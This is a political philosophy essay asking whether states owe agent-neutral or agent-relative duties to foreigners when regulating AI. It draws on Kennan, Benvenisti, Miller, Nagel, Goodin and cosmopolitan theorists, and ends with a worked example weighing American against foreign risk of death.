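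A state's duty to protect its own citizens would also lapse if someone else protected them, so this comparison isn't a complete test of agent-neutrality. The AI duty is agent-neutral because it is justified by fewer deaths, a good that can be described without referring to Americans or to what America does. States differ only in what they can do to prevent those deaths, and Parfit's definition allows for that.

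More worryingly, very few people have gone through Tui's four steps with AI in mind. Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss a climate sceptic who pays his petrol tax only because he fears punishment. He hasn't willed that the state cut emissions on his behalf, so the state cannot discharge his duty for him. It can only dissolve the duty, by dealing with the problem. Most voters have probably never asked their government to protect foreigners from AI, and some would object if it did.

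However, the transfer isn't the only possible source of the state's duty. Collins and Lawford-Smith say that a group may have a duty to pursue some good merely because it can. Where people do transfer their duties, the state has a second sufficient justification, and its action also counts as theirs. For AI, the state's duty probably has to rest mostly on its capacity, and for China it certainly does. Transferring a duty to a state requires some political participation, and Collins and Lawford-Smith suspect that the only members of a dictatorship, in their sense, are a small circle of elites. If a state's duties came only from its people's transfers, the states that listened least to their people would have the fewest duties, which can't be right.

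States also acquire some duties that don't derive from the duties of individuals. Britain's promise to host the 2012 Olympics gave it a duty to host them, though no Briton had a prior duty to see the Games held in London. A state that harms someone also acquires a duty to repair the harm. A duty to keep an agreement on AI testing, or to compensate people for a disaster that the government helped to cause, would be of this kind. Such duties are usually agent-relative, since they depend on what the particular state has promised or done.

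The account also helps assign blame. Collins and Lawford-Smith apply it to Australia's 2012 policy of sending asylum seekers who arrived by boat to Nauru, which they assume was unjust. Voters may have failed by not pressing for reform, and the state may have failed by ignoring those who did. Officials may have made things worse by performing their roles well. If the United States neglected the dangers of its AI to people abroad, an American who had never thought about the matter would share some of the blame, but less than a senator who blocked an inspection regime.

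### Kennan's objection

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a government may act on it. The classic statement of this view comes from George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote that "Government is an agent, not a principal." He argued that its primary obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, not to the moral impulses of some of that society's members. He compared a government to a lawyer with a client or a doctor with a patient. A lawyer has to argue her client's case even if she privately thinks the other side deserves to win.

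The interests Kennan had in mind were military security, the integrity of the country's political life and the well-being of its people. He thought these came with being a sovereign state and were neither good nor bad. He also thought that anyone who accepts office accepts the job of looking after them, and needs no further moral justification for doing it. He added that doing this job properly would leave the United States government very little energy for anything else.

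The objection is strong when applied to AI. Suppose the US government delays a model for a year because it might help someone release a pathogen in South Asia. American patients wait longer for drugs the model would have helped discover, American companies lose sales, and a rival country may catch up. Hardly any of this harm falls on the officials who ordered the delay. A lawyer who gives her client's savings to strangers is a thief, however good the cause, even though it would be generous to give away her own. It doesn't help much to say that the client ought to have given the money away, because even if you owe a tenth of your income to the poor, your accountant can't send it to them without asking you.

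Kennan also doubted that a government could find out what morality requires of it abroad. He argued that there were no internationally accepted standards, only fine phrases vague enough for almost any government to sign. An American government that tried to act for humanity would, in his view, in practice act on American ideas of what humanity needs. He also held that each government has its own people to look after. In *Foreign Policy, Nonmilitary*, a chapter of a later book, Kennan granted that a country has interests as a member of the international community, but he put its own narrower interests first because nobody else can run its society for it.

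Kennan's 1985 essay is less hard-nosed than its most quotable lines suggest. He wrote that a government escapes moral reproach only if its idea of national security is reasonable, which requires treating other countries' security needs as equally legitimate. An American who wanted to race to superintelligence for national security would therefore have to admit that China has just as good a reason to fear the result.

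Kennan also thought that a government should apply morality in foreign policy to its own conduct, chiefly by avoiding bad acts. He objected to lecturing other governments about theirs. "Without the power to compel change, there is no responsibility for its absence," he wrote. That principle would largely excuse the US government for what happens in Chinese laboratories, but not for what happens in American ones, where it can compel a great deal. So even on Kennan's principles, a government may have duties to people abroad, but they would be agent-relative, covering the dangers it causes or controls.

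The comparison with lawyers also implies limits on what a government may do for its citizens. A lawyer must put her client first, but she may not bribe a juror for him, because he has no right to bribe a juror himself. Likewise, a doctor may not take a stranger's kidney for her patient. Agents can have only the permissions their principals can give them. If Americans have no right to expose Bolivians to a serious risk for the sake of cheaper software, they can't give a president that right by electing one.

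### Two pictures of the state

This deals with harm, but an agent-neutral duty also requires a government to help people it hasn't endangered, and Kennan's objection is strongest there. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan attacked the view of the state behind that objection. In *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), he contrasted two views of what a state is for. On one, which he called the discretionary association view, a state is like a club that its members freely set up for their mutual benefit, and the government manages it for them. Outsiders have a right not to be injured by the club, but it has no duty to act on their behalf.

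Buchanan was writing about military intervention to stop atrocities. On the club view, a government that sent soldiers to stop a genocide abroad, with no benefit to its own citizens, would betray the people who had entrusted it with their money and their sons. He found this very hard to believe, and proposed instead that the state is an instrument of justice. On his view, we all have a limited duty to help ensure that everybody lives under institutions that protect their basic rights, and states are the most effective means of doing so. In a later essay, *In the National Interest* (2005), he rejected the claim that a government may always base its foreign policy on the national interest alone, and therefore also the stronger claim that it must.

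A defender of the view that the state is a club for its members' benefit could answer that Buchanan makes this view harsher than it need be. John Locke, the most famous advocate of government by consent, thought that people had duties to preserve the rest of mankind before they formed any state, and joining one doesn't obviously cancel those duties. The ninety villagers could not escape their duty to help the earthquake victims by forming a housing association with a rule against charity. So someone can hold the club view and still expect the state to help outsiders. That weakens Buchanan's contrast but supports his conclusion, because on either view a government's mandate leaves room for duties to people abroad.

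Justifying a policy to a government's own members is different from justifying it to everyone else. If Congress passed a law that left foreign hospitals exposed to American AI, voters' enthusiastic support would make it easy to justify to Americans but no easier to justify to a patient in La Paz. Kennan's comparison of a government to a lawyer concerns only what a government owes the people it represents.

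A state that spends taxes on people abroad can be compared to an accountant who gives away a client's money. The comparison is imperfect because people can give their own money to the poor, but they can't inspect a laboratory or negotiate a treaty themselves. If people have duties that only a state can carry out, a rule that states may never do so would leave those duties permanently unmet. Most rich democracies also tax their citizens for foreign aid, and few people call this embezzlement, though they argue about the amount.

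These replies seem to show that a mandate limits the duty substantially but doesn't cancel it. Officials are spending other people's money and risking other people's safety, so they should get authority openly, in legislation if possible, rather than quietly act on their own consciences. They may also refuse burdens that are disproportionate for the citizens who bear them, a condition that Collins and Lawford-Smith attach to every duty in their account. Buchanan's argument also leaves in place a government's special duties to its own people. A president who gave up his country's defences because this slightly lowered the expected number of deaths worldwide would still be failing at his job.

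### Trustees of humanity

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti takes a middle position: a government keeps its special responsibility for its own citizens but must also answer to outsiders whom its policies affect. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small flat in a tower block with two hundred families and no way to move out. In an earlier version of the theory, Benvenisti (2011) argued that states should take account of effects beyond their borders even where no treaty requires it.

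In a summary of the article for an online debate in *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti gave three grounds for this. The first is self-determination, the idea that people should have some control over their own lives. If every country exercises it only among its own nationals, people everywhere lose control to foreign governments whose decisions affect them. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

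The duties Benvenisti derives are deliberately minimal. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy and give those affected a voice in the process. It must accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and in catastrophes it may have to accept some loss. These duties apply to legislatures, courts and executives. They don't depend on reciprocity, although a state may take its absence into account. Benvenisti thinks international law already contains parts of these duties, for instance in ships' rights of passage through straits.

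If the United States were considering rules for the internal testing of AI agents, its officials would, on this view, have to ask how the tests might affect computer systems abroad and hear from the governments and people who run those systems. They should also require companies to tell a foreign government promptly when an agent breaks into its systems, because this would place almost no burden on the American public. Requiring a further six months of testing for every model would be more of a burden. In that case Benvenisti lets a government give priority to its own citizens, as long as it has considered those affected abroad and is accountable to them to a "non-negligible degree".

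Few serious safety measures are free, so for transformative AI a lot depends on the exception for catastrophes. The exception plainly covers sending help after a disaster, but it is less clear whether it covers paying to reduce a 1 per cent chance of one, which is the kind of prevention AI policy mostly involves. The trustee's duties are demanding if it does, but otherwise a government could meet nearly all of them with a public consultation and a warning system.

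Benvenisti's trustee also differs from a state with an agent-neutral duty. Except perhaps in a catastrophe, the trustee is accountable only for how its own policies affect outsiders, which makes its duty agent-relative.

### Objections to trusteeship

One democratic objection is that giving foreigners a hearing seems to make citizens' votes count for less. Citizens choose the government, pay for it and obey its laws, and none of them agreed to this. The usual answer is that foreigners would be heard but wouldn't get a vote. American agencies already accept comments from foreigners on proposed rules, and remain free to reject them. But a hearing that never changes anything is worth little, and if it does change things, the objection returns. Benvenisti's best reply is probably that democracy is valuable partly because it gives people some say over what happens to them, and this applies to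 the Australian whose records an American agent might reach.

A hearing may also help the strong more than the weak. Christopher McCrudden, a human-rights lawyer, raised this point in his *AJIL Symposium* comment. The duties apply equally to all states, so Haiti would have to consider American interests just as the United States would have to consider Haiti's. In a recent example involving AI, the American ambassador objected to Australia's online safety bill. He was speaking for foreigners whom the bill would affect, and on Benvenisti's view Australia should have listened. Governments with large embassies and companies with large legal departments are much better equipped than a Bolivian clinic to make their case as affected stakeholders.

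McCrudden sympathised with Benvenisti's aim but doubted the argument's foundations. Benvenisti relies on the equal moral worth of all individuals without explaining what makes them equal, and McCrudden thought the explanation would affect what duties follow. If the basis is human dignity, for example, it might support only a duty not to violate foreigners' basic rights, which is much weaker than a duty to consider their interests in every decision. He also found no historical evidence that humanity had ever granted states territory on conditions, and he denied that the duties were minimal, since they would affect the whole of government.

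He suggested three more modest grounds for looking after people abroad: enlightened self-interest, promises, and membership of a shared community. These would be enough to cover an ally such as Australia, but they offer much less to a poor country with no relevant treaty and no leverage.

The word "trustee" also has an ugly past. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2015) responds to several scholars who had examined that past. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist on whom Benvenisti draws, wrote that Europeans could lawfully settle land that "savages" didn't particularly need. The European powers that divided up Africa at Berlin in 1885 professed concern for the well-being of its inhabitants. After the First World War, the League of Nations used the language of trust for a new form of colonial rule. David Dyzenhaus, one of the scholars, recalled the German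 jurist Carl Schmitt's warning that whoever invokes humanity already has a firm idea of what humanity requires.

Benvenisti admits all of this and keeps the word "trustee" anyway. He takes it from domestic public law, where English judges had used the idea of a trust since the early seventeenth century to restrain officeholders. Gandhi knew how colonial rulers had used the idea and still drew on it to argue that the rich hold their wealth for the poor. Benvenisti argues that people need trustees precisely when they can't check what someone is doing, so they should be suspicious of a trustee and demand an account. He thinks "stewardship" would be worse because it sounds innocent.

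His other answer is that the colonial trustee claimed a right to interfere in other people's countries, whereas his must let outsiders interfere a little in its decisions. The difference is real, and it is a useful check on the argument that "we" should build superintelligence before somebody worse does. A government that raced ahead on humanity's behalf without consulting anyone outside its borders would be a trustee only in the colonial sense.

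In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several ways, above all by requiring states to have regard for others and by rejecting a purely domestic idea of their responsibilities. He also thinks his theory can explain when states' obligations over greenhouse gases arise, which the court left open. His reading calls for some caution because he is judging how well the court agrees with him. The court also used the phrase about fairness between generations, and a duty to future people doesn't automatically extend to foreigners alive now. Still, the court's use of the phrase shows that the idea has spread beyond law journals.

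### Strumia's argument from citizenship

Benvenisti and his critics mostly treat foreigners' interests as competing with citizens' interests. Strumia (2024), in *The Citizen as Other*, argues that this is a mistake because citizens belong both to a national community and to humanity. She infers that a state that represents its citizens must represent them in both capacities, which includes protecting them from threats to the whole planet. She adds that a citizen who sees herself as a member of humanity has reason to recognise the foreigner as someone in the same position. Strumia concludes that a state should act towards outsiders partly as a trustee for its own citizens and partly as a surrogate for the outsiders' states.

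She illustrates the idea with the Truman Little White House, a museum in Florida where a sign says the state holds it in trust for the citizens of the world. On her reading, Florida should hold the museum for Floridians in their capacity as members of humanity, and in doing so will hold it for everyone else.

Strumia's main application is migration. International law gives everyone a right to leave any country but hardly any right to enter another. A government that wants its own citizens to be free to live abroad can't secure this alone, because any other state may turn them away. Governments therefore depend on one another's treatment of foreigners. On Strumia's account, each state admits outsiders in the expectation that some other state, not necessarily the one those outsiders came from, will do the same for its citizens.

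The argument carries over to AI quite well. Regulating American companies can't protect Americans from a catastrophe that begins in a Chinese laboratory, and China has the same problem in reverse. Each government has to rely on the other to look out for foreigners. This is also a reply to Kennan on his own terms, because the citizens a government represents have interests beyond the border, and a good representative would attend to them.

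Strumia's argument works best where the interests of citizens and people abroad coincide. Everybody wants to avoid a global catastrophe, but Americans don't necessarily lose when a radiology program trained on American scans misreads the scans of Bolivians. They may even get the program sooner and more cheaply if nobody checks how it performs in Bolivia. Strumia could say that Americans, as members of humanity, have a stake in how well AI serves people everywhere, but that interest is much weaker than the patient's own interest in a correct diagnosis. Outsiders enter Strumia's social contract as what she calls third-party beneficiaries, so the Bolivian patient's claim on the American government depends on a bargain between that government and its citizens.

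## How far a government may put its own citizens first

Few people object if the American government does more for a patient in Ohio than for one in La Paz, but people disagree about why it may do so, and the reason affects how much more it may do. Nationalists appeal to the bond between members of a nation, and statists to the power a state has over its citizens. Others treat borders as a convenient way to divide labour, with each government looking after some of the world's people. Cosmopolitans think everyone's claims start out equal, and doubt that any of these reasons justifies much favouritism.

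In some ways, the law protects foreigners abroad from a government more than it protects that government's own citizens. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, listed several things that a state may do to its own citizens but not to foreigners abroad. It may draft its citizens into the army, tax what they earn overseas, and let a factory's fumes damage their health, but it may not let those fumes harm people across the border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped nuclear reactor operators' liability for an accident at $560 million. He argued that if a meltdown near Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have accepted the cap as a limit on what Canadians were due. By the same reasoning, an American cap on AI companies' liability for accidents would not limit what injured Australians were due.

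Goodin used the law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. Laws can be wrong, but the pattern he found in them is hard to dismiss. A state owes its citizens more help than it owes foreigners, yet it may also impose more on them. A theory that simply gave citizens extra weight in every decision would account for the extra help but not the extra burdens.

### Shared nationality

Philosophers use "nation" to mean a group whose members share things like a language, a history and a public culture, and who recognise one another as belonging together. A nation need not have its own state. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, the British political theorist David Miller (2005) argues that belonging to a nation creates special duties. For a relationship to create such duties, it must be valuable in itself, it must not rest on injustice, and the duties must be an essential part of it.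 Friendship meets these conditions, since part of being a friend is doing more for someone than you would for a stranger. Miller thinks nations meet them too. He adds that national feeling supports democracy and social justice. People probably find it easier to pay taxes for strangers if they think of them as compatriots.

Warm feelings towards compatriots do little to justify favouring them. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, notes that experimenters have made people favour one another merely by telling them that they all overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. Shared culture is also a weak justification, because no set of values belongs to every member of a nation and to nobody else. McMahan compares nationalists who appeal to a "national character" with racists who treat skin colour as a sign of moral character. He also thinks that shared values could at most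 make favouritism permissible, whereas nationalists hold that it is a duty. Two philosophers who both value rational argument, for example, don't owe each other anything on that account. If they did, either could end the obligation by ceasing to value rational argument.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that compatriots deserve more because they are alike. It is weaker against Miller, whose argument rests on the relationship between compatriots and what it makes possible. McMahan himself concludes that members of a nation have special duties, but for two other reasons. They cooperate, so they owe one another fair play, and the nation has given them a language, institutions and much else, so they owe it some gratitude. These reasons apply well to a government, because its citizens pay for its work and obey its laws. But duties of fair play extend to anyone who contributes. If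 a Bolivian hospital's scans helped to train an American radiology program, the hospital would have a small claim of the same kind.

Another common objection is that nationality is a matter of luck, so being born American looks like a poor reason for anyone to be owed more. The philosopher Nils Holtug defends this argument against Miller in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*. Miller's reply, which Saylor Academy republished as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, is that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" begs the question. Both sides agree that people don't deserve their nationality, but they dispute whether it can affect what people are owed, and luck alone doesn't settle that. A child has done nothing to deserve her parents, but they still owe her more than they owe the child next door. Miller still has to show that a nation of 340 million strangers is enough like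 a family or a friendship for similar duties to arise, and his opponents have reason to be sceptical.

Under Miller's nationalism, as Holtug describes it, justice requires equality only among compatriots, but it still requires that people elsewhere have enough. An American who accepted this view could object to big differences in access to medical AI between Ohio and California. She could object to the same differences between Ohio and La Paz only if they left people in La Paz without enough.

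### Shared coercion

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, accepts humanitarian duties to everyone, including duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights. But he thinks demands for equality hold only among people who live under the same state. In his view, a state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, which it does not claim to do for foreigners. Citizens are subject to the laws and, in theory, their authors, so they can ask why the laws leave some of them worse off than others.

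*Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that Nagel's humanitarian duties are fulfilled once people's basic needs are met, whereas his egalitarian duties involve comparing people with one another and so continue however rich everyone gets. Suppose AI makes some Americans billionaires and puts others out of work. The unemployed Americans can complain about the gap itself, because their government made the property and tax laws that produced it. On Nagel's view, a Bolivian who loses his job at a call centre can't make that complaint to the US government, but he does have a claim if he can't feed his children.

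In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) reached a similar conclusion while insisting that his theory was impartial between everyone in the world. Coercion threatens people's control over their own lives, so a state must justify it to each person it coerces, and limits on inequality are part of that justification. No one's life matters more than anyone else's, and the same principle applies to Bolivia and its citizens as to the United States and its own, much as every company must pay its own employees.

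The best-known division between domestic and international justice comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on the subject. Rawls allowed inequalities in things like income within a society only if they benefit the worst-off group, but he imposed no such test between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that his later book, *The Law of Peoples*, set out eight principles, which include respecting human rights and assisting "burdened societies", those too poor or too weakly governed to sustain a decent political order. The duty of assistance ends once a society can run its own affairs decently, even if it remains much poorer than the countries helping it. Rawls also doubted that money was usually the main thing such societies needed. For AI, his duty would support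 helping a struggling government build courts and regulators that work, and perhaps train people to test imported software. A permanent share of AI profits would be much harder to justify on this basis.

Critics reply that states also coerce many people who aren't their citizens. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that countries can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization, because they would lose access to the markets they depend on. Arash Abizadeh points out that border guards use force against foreigners. American controls on chip exports might be another case, since the countries they target had no say in them. Statists can answer that stopping someone at a border, or refusing to sell him something, is different from governing almost every part of his life. That answer seems right for export controls as they now stand.

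I think Nagel's theory would face a harder case if American AI systems came to run much of another country's schooling, policing and medicine while nobody claimed to act in its people's name. The theory would still treat those people as outsiders. It would be odd if a state could owe people less because it had never claimed to represent them. Humanitarian duties would remain, as Nagel could reply, but they wouldn't include any right to complain about inequality.

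Statism is easy to misuse in arguments about AI safety. Its defenders ask whether a government must reduce inequality between its citizens and people abroad. They don't claim that a government may endanger those people, and the argument from coercion doesn't support that claim. For example, it would be very strange if the American government were allowed to expose Bolivians to a pathogen because it had never taxed them.

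### The lifeguard argument

Goodin explains the priority of citizens without giving them any special importance. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has general duties to everyone else, both to help and not to harm.
2. People carry out some of these duties better if particular agents take responsibility for particular parts of the job.
3. Where that is so, we should divide up the responsibility.
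4. National borders divide it up by matching each person with a government.
5. So each government has a special responsibility for its own citizens, but this has no moral force beyond that of the general duties behind it.

Goodin thinks governments are like lifeguards and hospital doctors. If hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. Rescue is then her job in particular, although everyone on the beach wants the swimmer to survive. Similarly, a hospital patient does better with one doctor who knows the case than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. A government can get to know the circumstances of a few million people, but not of eight billion.

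Goodin's argument shows how an agent-neutral duty can produce an agent-relative one, though he doesn't use those terms. If dividing up the work is the best way to keep everyone safe from dangerous AI, each government acquires a duty to keep *its own* people safe. Goodin divides a common aim according to whom each agent protects, rather than what each can contribute, as Parfit did, and so comes close to the ordinary view that a government should look after its citizens.

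Only duties to help need dividing up in this way. Someone has to be appointed to rescue swimmers, but everyone on the beach can refrain from drowning them at the same time without being assigned to do so. Each government therefore still has the full duty not to harm foreigners, which fits the law on factory fumes and nuclear reactors. A government may still impose burdens such as taxes on its own citizens, because it needs these burdens to run the schemes that look after everyone in its care.

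Goodin prefers this account to the idea that a state is a club for mutual benefit. Such a club would have reason to expel members who will always cost more than they contribute, such as people born with severe disabilities. It should also admit any foreign worker who pays in more than they take out. States don't expel their disabled citizens, and most of us are glad of it. On Goodin's view, a government must look after everyone assigned to it, just as a lifeguard can't choose to rescue only the good swimmers.

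McMahan objects that this sort of argument gives the wrong reason. No parent thinks that she must care for her son because the arrangement is administratively efficient, or that she could hand him over if somebody found a better one. The objection is powerful for parents but weaker for governments, whose relations with their citizens are much more like a doctor's with her patients. I don't feel insulted that the hospital assigned me to my doctor, and I would expect a new one if she were bad at her job.

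McMahan's other, more awkward objection is that if we divided responsibility for the world's people with only their welfare in mind, we would hardly put the poorest people in the care of the poorest governments. Rich countries can often do more for them than their own countries can. So an argument meant to explain why citizens come first may show that they often shouldn't. Goodin accepts this, and says that governments without enough resources to look after their citizens should get help or be reorganised. He concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often wrong, and "perhaps ordinarily" so. The theory is therefore a poor defence of current practice, though governments' failure to live up to it doesn't make it false.

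### People whose governments can't protect them

The division of labour lets a government concentrate on its own citizens because other governments are looking after theirs. Goodin compares this to a court, where a lawyer may press her client's case as hard as she can if everyone else has a lawyer too. He says a person whose protector is unwilling or unable to act, or who has no protector at all, becomes the "residual responsibility" of all states. He had in mind refugees, who are like a hospital patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error, and who therefore becomes the responsibility of every doctor there.

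Most of the world's people are in this position for some AI risks. The Bolivian government may build roads and run schools well, but it has no authority over American laboratories. If someone used an American model to make a contagious pathogen, the Bolivian government would have limited ability to keep it out. This gap in protection exists only for certain threats, and the responsibility it creates is limited to them, so the US government wouldn't have to run Bolivia's schools. Governments can also deal with some AI risks themselves. Australia, for example, could have found and fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal, even though it couldn't supervise OpenAI's internal tests.

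A host government can't leave it to other governments to protect their people when those governments are unable to. Goodin says it would be wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly against people who have nobody to speak for them. American officials deciding whether a biology model needs another six months of tests can't dismiss the risk to Bolivians as the Bolivian government's responsibility.

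It is less clear which government has to act. Goodin says that the duty towards refugees falls on states as a group and not on any one of them, which makes it easy for each to wait for the others. But he also describes a simpler case, in which you are the only person who can save someone from drowning, so the duty is yours without anyone assigning it. Goodin wasn't writing about AI, but the US government seems to be in much the same position with a model trained in California, because only it can order the company to keep testing. The Chinese government has that responsibility for a model trained in Shanghai, and if it fails, the US and other governments share whatever responsibility remains.

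A host government that dislikes such an open-ended duty can instead help other governments protect their own people. In one of Goodin's footnotes, bathers who want to swim without having to rescue anyone must make sure that the beach has a lifeguard. Likewise, states that want to attend only to their own citizens must make sure that everyone else has a competent protector. The United States could do part of this fairly cheaply by sharing the results of safety tests and warning other countries about breaches. But prompt warnings wouldn't help much against a pandemic, and that sort of threat may have to be controlled at the source.

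Like trusteeship, this responsibility could become an excuse for running other people's affairs. Goodin's critics raised a version of this worry, saying his theory implied that a very poor state should volunteer to become a rich one's colony. He answered that this would follow only if its people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power looked after them instead of exploiting them. Neither condition is likely to hold. The unprotected mostly need an AI superpower to control its own companies, which doesn't require it to govern anyone else.

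### Equal claims everywhere

Nagel, though not a cosmopolitan, stated the case for cosmopolitanism well. In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, he wrote that being born in a poor country affects someone's fate as arbitrarily as being born into a poor family in a rich country. If we think it unjust that a talented child in Ohio has worse prospects because her parents are poor, it is hard to see why a child in La Paz should have worse prospects because her country is poor.

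Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own method to argue, against him, that principles of justice should cover the whole world. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for a single society if they didn't know their own place in it, including their class and talents. Beitz replied that countries now depend on one another so much that the choosers shouldn't know their nationality either. They would then choose principles for the whole world and judge its institutions by how well the worst-off people anywhere did. Pogge argued that nationality is an accident of birth, like race, sex or class. If you didn't know whether you would be American or Bolivian, and had only about a one in 24 chance of being American, you would have little reason to choose rules that let American AI policy ignore Bolivians.

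Brian Barry, a British political theorist, thought that trade was too thin a connection to support Beitz's conclusion. He pointed out that prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons, and nobody thinks the Beaker Folk formed a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. Beitz could reply that the Beaker Folk had nothing like the modern world's trade rules and financial institutions. A cosmopolitan can also argue without appealing to trade. In *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, Simon Caney argues against Blake that egalitarian principles apply globally, and that it is unjust for some people to have vastly better opportunities for a fulfilling life than others. Caney's approach starts from what people are entitled to as human beings, so Barry's objection weakens it only slightly.

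Miller makes the practical objection that national identity makes people willing to pay for one another's schools and hospitals, while "humanity" has never made them willing to pay for much. He thinks a purely cosmopolitan morality therefore lacks a motive. A cosmopolitan could reply that we can have a duty even if people lack the motivation to carry it out. The reply is fair, but it doesn't much help a minister who needs votes. The problem is more serious for some cosmopolitan demands than for others. Equalising opportunities across the world would take enormous solidarity, much more than requiring a company to test a model properly before release.

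These demands come from different versions of cosmopolitanism. Valentini (2009) uses the word for the view, defended by Beitz, Pogge and Caney, that liberal principles of distributive justice should apply globally. In the broader sense, cosmopolitanism means only that each person counts equally as an object of moral concern. Goodin is a cosmopolitan in that sense, since he thinks borders matter only as a way of looking after everyone. Blake is too, and he is also a statist. A government can therefore weigh Bolivian and American lives equally when it decides whether a model is safe, without accepting that Bolivians should have American incomes.

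### Harm, help and basic rights

These philosophers disagree much less about harming foreigners than about helping them. McMahan shows why by considering parents, whose partiality almost everyone accepts. A mother may buy her son an expensive present when the money would do more good for poorer children. Most people think she may save him from drowning even if this means leaving two strangers' children to drown. But she may not kill a stranger's child to get organs for two of her own. Partiality has most scope in handing out benefits, less in preventing harm, and very little in causing it. McMahan expects the limits to be tighter among compatriots, because their relationship is weaker, so a government presumably may not kill a foreign child to save its own citizens.

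According to a summary of his article, Miller agrees that a government must not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to secure large benefits for its own people. In his view, it may give compatriots extra weight when it provides help or protects people from a third party. Its duty to step in after another government has failed is weaker still, and usually comes after social justice at home. He admits that fairness to foreigners and justice at home can conflict in areas such as trade and the environment, and that no simple rule determines which should take priority.

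The category of protection from third parties could matter a lot for AI, because most advanced AI comes from private companies. If an American agency releases a dangerous pathogen, the US government has violated people's rights and Miller's strict rule applies. If OpenAI's model helps someone else release one, the government may say that it only failed to protect Bolivians from a third party, and that it was entitled to put Americans first. This excuse is weaker if the government helped fund or shield the company, so a nationalist has to decide how far the US government is responsible for what American companies do. Goodin would find the excuse less convincing, because no other government can restrain those companies on behalf of the people affected.

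Nationalists and statists also accept that everyone has certain basic rights. Miller counts the protection of human rights among the demands of global justice, and Nagel includes it among his humanitarian duties. Rawls's list of human rights covers a minimum of physical security and material prosperity. Partialists treat a government's duty not to violate basic rights as close to absolute, but they are much less firm about its duty to secure them for people who lack them, because each government can say that others should act first.

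An example in the Stanford entry illustrates the difference. If the lost city of Atlantis surfaced tomorrow, philosophers who tie distributive justice to shared institutions, whether those of one state or of the world economy, would say that we didn't yet owe the Atlanteans an equal share of our wealth. None would say that we could poison them, and most would probably also think that we should feed them if they were starving and we had food to spare.

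An engineered pandemic would push people below any plausible floor, but losing a call-centre job normally wouldn't unless it led to destitution. Being poorer than Americans doesn't breach the floor, and only global egalitarians think it unjust in itself. Pogge has tried to narrow the gap between global egalitarians and nationalists by arguing that rich countries *harm* the poor when they impose economic rules that foreseeably keep them in poverty. If he is right, much of what we call help means ending a harm, and even nationalists should treat it as urgent. The claim is controversial because it depends on what would have happened to poor countries under different rules.

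### Twelve foreigners to one American

An example with invented figures shows where the positions disagree. Suppose the US government has built a powerful biology model and could start using it now. The model would help to develop drugs and vaccines, which for several years would go only to Americans. But its results would also leak and make it easier to create new pathogens. Overall, using the model now would lower the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by one percentage point and raise it for each of the other 7.9 billion people by half a point.

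| | People | Change in each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 340 million | 1 percentage point lower | 3.4 million avoided |
| Everyone else | 7.9 billion | 0.5 percentage points higher | 39.5 million added |

A government that simply weighed these deaths would approve the policy only if it gave an American's life more than about 12 times the weight of a foreigner's (39.5 ÷ 3.4). This threshold depends on the size of the country as well as the size of the risks. There are about 23 foreigners for every American, and the policy changes each foreigner's risk by half as much as each American's, so the threshold is roughly half of 23. Australia has about 27 million people, so its threshold for a policy with the same effects on each citizen and each foreigner would be about 150. A fixed weight of 12 would therefore allow the policy in the United States and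 rule it out in Australia, even though each citizen and each foreigner would gain or lose as much in both cases. That is a reason to doubt that any fixed weight captures what governments owe people abroad.

A government that cared only about its own citizens would approve the policy without needing the second row of the table. None of the other positions supports it. Cosmopolitans who judge policies by their results would reject it because it adds about 36 million deaths on balance. Goodin would reject it because the duty not to harm people applies across borders, and because the good of everyone could not justify a division of labour that produced such results. Miller would reject it without calculating the net effect, since on his view a government may not trade foreigners' basic rights for benefits to compatriots. Nagel and Rawls also accept basic rights for everyone. Their arguments for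 giving citizens fairer shares don't imply that citizens' lives are worth more than other people's, so it would be a mistake to ask them how many foreigners' lives equal one citizen's.

This agreement assumes that raising someone's risk of death by half a percentage point can violate their rights. Consent to risk raises separate difficulties, but raising the risk that much for everyone outside America is not a borderline case.

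Suppose instead that the policy raises everyone else's risk by only 0.04 percentage points. It would cause about 3.2 million deaths abroad and still prevent 3.4 million at home. A cosmopolitan who counted every life equally and cared only about the total would narrowly approve. A cosmopolitan who believed in individual rights might not, and Miller would refuse if the risk still violated foreigners' basic rights. So a nationalist can be stricter about endangering foreigners than someone who gives them the same weight as his compatriots. They disagree here about whether a government may harm some people to save slightly more, not about national loyalty.

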